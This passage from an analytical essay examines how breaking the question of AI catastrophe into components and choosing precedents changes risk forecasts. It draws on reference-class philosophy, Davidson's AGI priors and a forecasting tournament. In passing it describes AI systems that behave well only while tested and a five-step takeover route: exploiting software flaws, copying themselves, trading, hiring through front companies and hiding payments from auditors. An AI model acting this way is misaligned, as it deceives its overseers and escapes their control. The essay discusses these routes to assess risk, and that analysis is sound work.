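Experts also leave out branches when they draw the tree themselves, and Slovic and colleagues give several examples from engineering. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Someone who had treated the five systems as independent and multiplied their chances of failing would have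 underestimated the risk of losing them all. Safeguards against a misaligned AI system could also fail together, for instance if they all relied on monitoring by a model with the same faults as that system.

The accuracy studies are harder to apply to AI risk. Those that found a benefit from splitting questions mostly concern quantities and series of figures, and niplav's questions had answers within months or a few years. A method that helps GPT-4 forecast news events might help people forecast AI catastrophe, but no one has scores for forecasts made 50 or 100 years ahead.

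Researchers could still measure how much the choice of components moves forecasts of AI risk by randomly giving some forecasters Carlsmith's six premises, others his three, and others a list of what survival requires, and asking everyone for an overall probability as well. They could also remove a route from half the lists and see whether forecasters raise the probability of the residual branch by the right amount. This would need far more people than Carlsmith's 12 reviewers or Good Judgment's 21 superforecasters. Ding and Feldman calculated that it would take 238 people to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in the study of job candidates, and 508 to detect the difference in bets.

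## How does the cut decide what counts as new about AI and which precedents apply?

The choice of components in a forecast of AI risk affects which past cases a forecaster considers. "A company releases a faulty product" brings to mind car recalls and withdrawn drugs, while "Machines take control from people" brings to mind either no past case or cases from outside the history of technology, such as one species displacing another. A forecaster who relies on past cases will therefore reach different estimates depending on which of these components the forecast includes.

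### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is English and has consumption, so it is unclear which statistic applies to him. Records of consumptive English people in Madeira would help, if enough of them had moved there. But his age, occupation and family history could matter too, and each extra detail leaves fewer similar people to count, until only he is left.

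Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised forecasters to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His advice rules out some poor choices, such as using figures for all adults when good figures exist for adults with the disease. It doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with Venn's English people and consumptives.

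Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability that gives useful guidance has its own version of the problem, not just those that define probability as frequency. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. John Smith then has one probability of dying in Madeira given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, rather than a single probability. Hájek thinks this removes the puzzle about which probability is the real one, but concedes that John Smith still doesn't know which one to act on.

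*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital can compare its predictions for thousands of patients with what happened, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has only one case and no outcome to compare it with.

Forecasters of AI risk also have to choose which event to forecast, a step Venn didn't face. In his example, everyone knew which event mattered to John Smith, and the only doubt was which people to compare him with. "AI" names a technology, and a technology has no frequency, so forecasters must name an event, such as "the safeguards fail", before they can ask whether to count burglaries, prison escapes or nuclear accidents as precedents. Choosing a component determines which outcome to look for and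 suggests where to look for it, so changing the component changes both.

### Three cuts of the same question

There are many ways to cut the question "Will humans lose control of AI by 2050?" into components. Losing control here means that AI systems run important parts of the world in ways that people can no longer correct. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause and severity, and call this "just one out of many possible outlooks". Other researchers sort them by who causes the harm, when it arises or whether anyone intended it. Grey and Segerie add that many of the more than 1,600 documented AI risks in one collection don't fit neatly into any one category.

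A forecast needs steps whose probabilities can be multiplied, as well as categories. The table gives three chains of steps for the question, with each step conditional on the earlier ones.

| Cut | Steps that must all happen | Steps with many precedents | Steps that look new |
|---|---|---|---|
| By stage of the technology's life | Researchers invent AI methods powerful enough to take control; companies turn them into products that act on their own; organisations adopt the products for important work; institutions fail to correct the problem in time | Products, adoption, institutional response | Invention |
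| By actor | Developers build a system with the wrong goals; users give it authority; states fail to restrain it; the system takes control and keeps it | Developers, users, states | The system itself |
| By barrier | A system starts to act dangerously (the hazard); nobody detects this in time; containment fails; recovery fails | Hazard, containment | Detection, if the system hides; recovery, if the loss is permanent |

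The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the future of AI by stage in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society. In an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are the early adopters.

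Narayanan and Kapoor use past cases to argue that each stage has a speed limit. AlphaZero learned chess in only hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but took more than two decades because safety restricted how far each round of driving could expand. Electricity had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

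Institutions also have precedents, such as the American steamboat, meatpacking, mining and garment industries, where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor say the right comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons but not power stations, because a country suffers the effects of its own reactor accidents and its public may turn against the technology.

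This cut places the most unusual possibility, that AI systems speed up AI research enormously, in the invention stage. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen suddenly. They also say their argument would hold even if it did, because they expect the benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. So a forecaster who uses this cut can accept that invention may be unprecedented and still base most of the forecast on precedents such as electricity and steamboats.

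The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among other objections, it denies that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. In these objections, the group accepts the stages but disputes the precedents that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to them.

Carlsmith's six premises are the nearest published example of a cut by actor, though they don't match the actors one to one. His premises on incentives and alignment difficulty mostly concern the people who build and deploy AI. High-impact failures depend on what the systems do, and disempowerment depends on a contest between the systems and everyone trying to stop them. The human actors have plenty of precedents. Companies have sold products they knew were dangerous, pilots have trusted autopilots for too long, and states have failed to agree on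 weapons limits.

Precedents for the systems themselves are harder to find. Carlsmith compares them with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to contain and clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. Because malfunctioning machines have not done this, writers on AI risk have often turned to living things for a precedent. One familiar argument is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, so people should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves.

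Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human dominance better than individual intelligence does. People can also shape the AI systems they build, which chimpanzees could not do with human evolution. He remains worried because intelligent agents have changed the planet so much, and because some control over how a system develops may not be enough.

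**By barrier.** Safety engineers often ask which defences a hazard must get past. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow several such defences for AI, including fail-safes, which return a faulty system to a safe state, and the principle of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access it needs. Financial markets offer an example of containment. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers to halt trading.

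Detection has equally good precedents as long as the hazard, like a gas leak, doesn't react to being watched. Recovery has precedents only for smaller disasters, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. Investigating crashes improved aviation because the lessons could be applied to later flights, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards.

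Different cuts suggest different precedents for an AI system that behaves well only while people test it. Cutting by stage makes the behaviour a product fault that testers missed. The nearest precedent might be Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. Cutting by actor makes the system an adversary, more like a spy. Cutting by barrier makes the behaviour a failure of detection, as when a burglar disables an alarm. Volkswagen's deception came to light, but a successful spy may never appear in any record, so a forecaster who counts cases of each kind will get different frequencies for the same behaviour.

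### From 1.4% to 30%

In a hypothetical example, one forecaster divides the question into stages and takes a precedent for each from the history of technology. Another uses only two components and takes the precedent for the last from cases in which one population displaced another as the dominant one.

| Forecaster | Component, given the earlier ones | Precedent | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
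| Stage | Researchers invent AI methods powerful enough to take control | Progress in computing | 0.6 |
| Stage | Companies turn them into products that act on their own | Commercial use of earlier inventions | 0.8 |
| Stage | Organisations adopt the products for important work by 2050 | Electrification | 0.3 |
| Stage | Institutions fail to correct the problem in time | Steamboats, meatpacking, aviation | 0.1 |
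| Displacement | Researchers invent AI methods powerful enough to take control | Progress in computing | 0.6 |
| Displacement | AI systems displace humans as the dominant population | Modern humans and Neanderthals | 0.5 |

The stage forecaster gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0144, or 1.4%. The displacement forecaster gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30%, about 21 times as much. Both give the first step 0.6, so they disagree only about what happens once somebody has invented the methods. The stage forecaster's other figures imply a 2.4% chance that humans then lose control, against 50% for the displacement forecaster. Nobody could coherently hold both views at once, but the same person could write down one list one day and the other list another day, and each would look reasonable by itself.

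Even if the stage forecaster became certain that institutions will fail, the total would rise only to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4%, still less than half of the displacement forecaster's figure. To reach 30%, the stage forecaster would have to expect much faster adoption, or accept that AI systems could take control without wide adoption, for instance from inside the company that developed them. A large part of the gap therefore depends on whether a system needs to be in wide use before it can take control. Neither forecaster lists that question. The stage forecaster assumes the answer is yes, and the displacement forecaster assumes it doesn't matter.

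The 0.5 for displacement is no firmer than the figures for adoption and institutions. Biologists have counted how often a species establishes itself after people bring it to a new region. Under Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter's "tens rule" of 1996, about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves, and about a tenth of those become pests. Replacing 0.5 with the resulting 1% would lower the displacement forecast from 30% to 0.6%. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the fish, mammals and birds introduced between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those spread. Using that 25% would give a forecast of 15%. Spreading through a new region is also much less than displacing the dominant species there. Like Venn's traveller, the displacement forecaster must decide whether to class an AI system with introduced species in general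 or with introduced vertebrates, although it is neither.

### Coarse cuts, fine cuts and the links between the parts

If a forecaster treats humans losing control of AI as a single event, it has no precedent. The only way to find past cases is to describe the event more broadly, for example as "a new technology permanently ends human control of the future", which has happened zero times in thousands of inventions. That count is accurate, but it groups a misaligned AI system with inventions like the zip fastener and leaves out every feature that made the forecaster ask about AI.

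Splitting the question finely has the opposite effect. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee into giving up a password. The attacker scans social media for personal information, picks people who have shared a lot of it, writes each one a personal message and uses the passwords obtained. They argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself and that the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. A model asked to write one persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences should lie outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers.

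An AI takeover also breaks down into familiar steps if the forecaster cuts it finely enough. The system finds a flaw in some software, as criminals do every day. It copies itself to other computers, as a graduate student's program did in 1988, disabling thousands of machines. It earns money by trading, as trading programs do; hires people who don't know whom they are working for, as front companies do; and hides the payments from auditors, as embezzlers do. But no single system has done all five in pursuit of its own objective.

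When each step has a precedent, what is new about AI is how the steps depend on each other, which a chain model represents as conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past cases give each of five steps a 30% chance of success, so the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But the people who hired through front companies in past cases had not just found a software flaw, copied themselves and made a fortune. If a system that manages the first step has a 90% chance at each later one, the product is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20%. That is 81 times higher, even though each 30% rate was accurate for the cases it came from.

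Dividing a system into many small parts does little harm when the parts barely affect one another, a property Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. Much of the evidence about AI so far concerns parts that do affect one another. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that powerful technologies have unpredictable effects because the effects emerge from complex interactions between technology and people. Their example is the popularity of AI companions, which surprised most observers. They also note that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not materialised.

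Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay gives a smaller example, a sepsis tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The data, the statistical method and the hospitals were all ordinary. The failure came from how they were connected, since a hospital needs the warning before the doctor prescribes anything.

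Forecasting AI stage by stage from past technologies can miss the surprises, which come from how products, users and institutions interact. But calling the whole event unprecedented and stopping there ignores good evidence about the parts, such as how often companies under pressure skip safety tests.

Forecasters also have to decide how to treat a component with no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where they think more observation would resolve much less of the uncertainty.

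The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't make a speculative risk small. If there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment are right, and a 30% chance of losing control if they are, multiplying the two gives 3%, twice the stage forecaster's whole estimate. The AI Futures Project objects to labeling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do want policymakers to make reducing the uncertainty a main goal and to make society more resilient. But they deliberately don't estimate probabilities, so their essay gives the forecaster no figure for the speculative component.

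### Counting attempts to build AGI

The choice of unit can have the same effect as the choice of component. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the chance that somebody would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He imagined a person isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, who learned each year only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not yet developed AGI. Davidson treated each unit of past effort as a *trial* that could have produced AGI but failed.

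The simplest version starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any trials. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) probability of success. With one trial a year, there were 64 failures by the start of 2020, so the next trial has a 1 in 66 chance of success. The chance of at least one success over 16 more years is about 20%.

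Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the very first trial. He replaced the 50% with an estimate based on past technologies, including ambitious ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build. In the simplest form of his model, if the first trial has a chance of 1/X, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is:

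m / (X − 1 + n + m)

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. Setting X = 2 returns Laplace's 20%.

Davidson then changed what counted as a trial. In one definition, described in Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking Semi-informative Priors*, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He also tried a definition based on the computation used to develop the largest systems. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 under each definition.

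| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimate in the central column almost quadruples, though every row uses the same evidence, that nobody had built AGI. The definitions based on effort give higher figures because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computation to grow quickly, which would put many more trials between 2020 and 2036 than a count of years would suggest.

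The size of the unit matters much less than its kind. Counting months instead of years, with a first-trial chance twelve times smaller, gives n = 768, m = 192 and X = 3,600, and the result is still about 4%. A forecaster can correct for using a smaller unit of the same quantity in this way, but not for switching from years to computation, because that switch reflects a different view of what brings AGI closer.

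Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with plausible inputs giving a range from 1% to 18%. He gave each kind of trial 30% of the weight and the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He said he set the weights by intuition. He found that the first-trial probability, which he drew from his reference classes, affected the result more than any other input. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a version of the Epoch AI explanation on the forum LessWrong, rejected the idea of a first-trial probability, saying that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and can't have a sensible probability.

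The figures are now of historical interest. Davidson wanted to know what to believe before looking at how close AI had come to matching people, and a forecaster in 2026 has much evidence about that. The figures are still a rare example of one person publishing answers under several definitions.

### Do some precedents fit better than others?

Some precedents are still better than others. In his 2003 paper *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that whether an inference from past cases is good depends on particular facts about the subject, not on a general rule. If some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples do, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties. If some samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't make an inference of the same form about all wax, because "wax" covers many different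 mixtures.

On this view, a forecaster who uses a precedent should state a fact that connects it to AI. The table applies this test to three of the invented figures.

| Component | Precedent | Fact that would justify using it | Does the fact hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption by 2050, 0.3 | Electrification | Large gains came only after people reorganised factories and retrained workers | Plausibly, while people run the work; less so if AI systems can do the reorganising |
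| Institutions fail, 0.1 | Steamboats, meatpacking, aviation | Regulators could make companies bear the costs of the harm they caused | In some industries but not in others |
| AI displaces humans, 0.5 | Modern humans and Neanderthals | The newcomers pursued their own interests, and the earlier population had no part in shaping them | The first half is in dispute and the second is false |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that safer companies have done better in self-driving cars, where people can easily trace a crash to a product and regulators can revoke a licence. With social media, by contrast, researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media, so a forecaster who takes the 0.1 from aviation assumes that the harm will be easy to trace.

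Nuclear accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen, so nuclear power is a good precedent only for AI accidents that do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of careless AI adoption. It would be false of a system that copied itself onto computers abroad, a case they treat under misalignment. A component called "AI accidents" might include both kinds, and the precedent would then apply to only some of the accidents in it.

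Replacing the weakest figures brings the two forecasts closer. If the stage forecaster raises the chance of institutional failure from 0.1 to 0.5, because the harm may be hard to trace, the total becomes 7.2%. If the displacement forecaster halves 0.5 to 0.25, because people shape AI systems and the Neanderthals didn't shape modern humans, the total becomes 15%. The displacement forecast is then about twice the stage forecast, down from 21 times. Raising the stage forecaster's figure for adoption from 0.3 to 0.6 would almost close the remaining gap. The new figures are as invented as the originals, and other choices would leave the forecasts further apart, but each forecaster can at least tell from the facts which figures to reconsider and in which direction.

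Norton's test works less well on the facts that matter most. Chemists examined a great many elements before they could rely on samples of one element being alike. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether advanced AI systems will pursue their own objectives, which is the fact that would connect them to rival species. Forecasters who disagree about AI will disagree about that fact too, so the test can show where they disagree but can't settle the dispute. Norton also denies that evidence always supports a definite probability. A strict follower might say that the Neanderthals justify some concern about AI but no number, so the displacement forecaster would have no probability to multiply.

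The test also applies to one inference at a time, after the forecaster has described the event. It can rule out electrification as a precedent for "organisations adopt AI by 2050", but it doesn't determine whether adoption should be a component. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue" raises a similar doubt about whether evidence alone can choose the descriptions we reason with.

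Past cases also cannot justify a figure for the links between steps in a fine cut, because they come from people and machines that performed the steps separately. Evidence about the links has to come from AI systems that attempt several steps in a row. A developer could test such systems in a closed environment and count how often a system that completes one step goes on to complete the next. That would replace the 30% or 90% in the five-step example with a measured frequency, though only for the systems and environment tested.

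## Does the forecaster's conclusion choose the components?

The stage forecaster and the displacement forecaster used different components and arrived at 1.4% and 30%. Each may have written down a sensible list, estimated the parts and accepted the result, in which case the choice of components had an *effect* on the conclusion. Or one may already have thought the risk was small and the other that it was large, and each may have settled on a list that agreed with that view. That would be *selection* of the components.

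In the experiments on fault trees and question wording, the researchers chose the categories, so the results show how categories affect estimates, not whether people choose categories to suit a conclusion. That kind of selection is harder to detect, since a forecaster usually publishes one breakdown and not the ones they tried or rejected. It also depends on the effect, because a forecaster can steer a total by choosing components only if different choices lead to different totals.

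Forecasters learn something when their choice of components changes their estimate, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did when ten steps took them far below their intuitive guess. Forecasters who choose components to fit a conclusion they already hold learn nothing, and their first impression then looks to readers like the result of a calculation.

### Where a prior view can get in

A forecaster has to decide which outcome needs an argument before listing any components. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this choice with a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6.

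Suppose a forecaster can see how AI leads to catastrophe in 10% of futures and how it turns out well in 30%, and has no idea about the other 60%. The forecaster will put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if they assume the unknown futures are safe unless there is an argument for catastrophe, and at 70% if they assume those futures are catastrophic unless there is an argument for safety.

The boundaries between components matter because the forecaster imagines the world at each one. Carlsmith puts a boundary at a trillion dollars of damage, so anyone estimating his next premise pictures people who have just lived through an enormous, visible disaster and asks whether they would still fail to regain control. The superforecasters' median for that premise was 5%. Someone who expects a sudden takeover has no reason to put a boundary there, because the disaster and the loss of control would be the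 same event. They might put it where a system becomes able to hide its intentions, after which the system's remaining steps look much easier.

Forecasters also choose when to stop splitting components. Suppose a forecaster who expects a risk of about 5% gives 60% to somebody building a powerful system, 40% to the system being misaligned and 50% to people failing to stop it. The product is 12%, which seems too high, so the forecaster splits the last component into three parts. Monitoring must miss the problem (60%), an attempted shutdown must fail (50%) and governments must respond too late (70%). These multiply to 21%, which lowers the total to 5%, and the forecaster stops. Someone who expected 12% would have stopped before this split, and someone who expected 2% would have kept splitting. The three parts should still have multiplied to 50%, but a forecaster who likes the new total has no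 reason to check.

Forecasters have the most freedom in setting the residual branch, because it contains no specific routes to argue about. A forecaster who gives 4% to takeover by cyberattack, engineered virus or gradual handover can add 1% or 15% for routes that nobody has thought of. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people usually add too little, so a large figure may be a sensible correction. It may also bring the forecast back to the total the forecaster had in mind before listing any routes.

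The components a forecaster chooses bring precedents with them, but the forecaster can still reject a precedent after seeing which conclusion it supports. A sceptic who hears that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents can object that the mammals didn't design the humans. A worried forecaster who hears that regulators made steamboats safe can object that steamboats didn't make plans. Both objections are good, but a forecaster who only ever thinks of one of them will end up with precedents that all support the same conclusion, even though each rejection was fair.

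### The same problem in statistics

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called choices like these *researcher degrees of freedom* in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). A conventional statistical test reports an effect 5% of the time when there isn't one. They simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could make such choices. A researcher who measured two related outcomes and reported whichever gave a significant result found a false effect 9.5% of the time. One who tested 20 people in each group, then added ten more if the result wasn't significant, found one 7.7% of the time. Combining four such freedoms raised the rate to 60.7%.

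They also ran a real experiment in which some students listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". By choosing what to measure and adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, they got a statistically significant result that the song had made the students almost a year and a half younger. Adding participants until a result is significant is much like splitting a component until the total looks right.

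Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that this can happen without any intent to deceive, even when the researcher analyses the data only once. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the difference shows up only among men, or only among women, the researcher can think of a reason for it. Whichever analysis the researcher runs will seem like the obvious one, but different data would have made another one seem obvious.

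A forecaster of AI risk can be in the same position. After reading that testers caught a model deceiving them, the forecaster may naturally make "testers fail to notice" a separate step and give it a low probability. If the testers had missed the deception, the forecaster might never have thought to include detection as a separate step.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much analysts' honest choices can affect a result. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and 20 of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams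 adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position, height or club, even though they had reviewed one another's methods before their final analyses.

The range slightly exaggerates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 26 lie between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest had a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, a reader who saw only one team's report could have reached either conclusion.

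Silberzahn and colleagues also asked the analysts at several points how likely they thought referee bias was. According to the abstract of *Many analysts, one dataset*, neither these beliefs, nor the analysts' expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained why the results differed. The choice of analysis clearly affected the results, but there was little sign that the analysts had chosen it to fit their beliefs.

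In a newer study, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) claim to have found selection. They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. Among the estimates from teams that favoured tougher laws, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% from teams that favoured relaxing them. Borjas and Breznau trace about two thirds of the difference between the two kinds of team to five research design decisions.

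Borjas and Breznau's result is the best statistical evidence that conclusions drive the choice of method, but other researchers dispute it, and it depends heavily on how the data are analysed. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post, describes a reply by Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who found that the link appears only after adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines. They also found that Borjas and Breznau don't explain why that adjustment should reveal it. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis. In 81 of them the effect of ideology was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

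Forecasters also have more freedom than these analysts did. Once an analyst has specified a model, the data determine the answer, but a forecaster chooses both the components and their probabilities, and so can reach a preferred total by adjusting the probabilities alone.

### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk came close to observing forecasters' conclusions shape their choice of components. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting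 at least a million years.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held calls that paired a sceptic with a concerned participant, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
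|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were giving to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. This last case is a small example of a precedent changing a conclusion that the forecaster might have been expected to defend.

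In a survey at the end, sceptics wrote that many different things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants wrote that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Yael, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

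The sceptics' summaries of the other side mentioned fast progress, incentives to be careless and the difficulty of alignment, but not the idea that survival needs many steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed this omission. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups understood each other's arguments well, which is mostly true. But the sceptics may have understood the other side's arguments better than its way of dividing the question.

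We would expect this pattern if forecasters' conclusions drove their choice of components, but also if an earlier belief shaped both. Someone who thinks advanced AI will have dangerous goals unless people succeed at something difficult will naturally list the things people must do. Someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly will list the things that would have to happen to disrupt it. Each chooses components that fit their view of the world, without aiming for a particular estimate.

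The main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. The strongest cruxes for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. So the two groups would probably have chosen different components if each had built its own forecast.

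One of the best cruxes for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. A typical sceptic and concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would reduce that gap to about 21.5 points on average, or by roughly 5%.

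A single crux could have explained much more of the disagreement. Suppose the two groups had disagreed only about whether AI would gain some dangerous ability by 2030, which the concerned group thought 50% likely and the sceptics 0.3%. If both groups thought the ability would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time, and that there was no danger without it, their forecasts would have been 20% and 0.12%, as they actually were, but by 2030 they would have agreed completely. No crux the participants found came close to this. This is partly because people who put the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would change their forecasts if several cruxes came true together.

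Changing the outcome being forecast brought the groups closer together than any crux did. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Asking only about 2100 therefore makes a disagreement about timing look partly like a disagreement about whether the outcome will happen at all.

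Long discussions sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. It classified about 34% of them as reporting that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% as reporting no shift and 41% as saying that it was complicated.

The institute has since scored the short-term forecasts from the earlier tournament, in which 169 people took part. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups were badly wrong about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached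 gold-medal scores in 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that questions due in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. Neither follow-up examines how forecasters divided the question into components.

### Same premises, different numbers

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly used his six premises, yet their forecasts varied widely. This is evidence that prior views don't enter a forecast mainly through the choice of components. If they did, giving everyone the same components should bring their forecasts closer together.

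It doesn't rule out selection, though. With six probabilities to choose, a reviewer can reach almost any overall estimate, and a single very low figure is enough to make the risk negligible. Thorstad, for example, gave alignment difficulty 0.1%. He may have had good reasons, and readers can at least see the figure and challenge it, which they can't do with a step or route that a forecaster left out.

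Soares and Lifland, who objected to Carlsmith's choice of components and wanted forecasters to start from survival or a lasting safe state, both gave much higher totals than he did. They may have noticed a flaw in his chain because its answer looked too low to them. That selection wouldn't make them wrong, since people who find a result implausible are often the ones who look hard enough to find a real mistake. But people tend to check results they like less carefully, so mistakes in those results may go unnoticed.

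By contrast, the superforecasters' answers suggest that the choice of components can affect a forecast even when the forecaster doesn't choose them. Good Judgment's panel chose neither Carlsmith's premises nor the separate questions about AGI, yet its answers to the two sets implied different levels of risk.

### Declining to decompose

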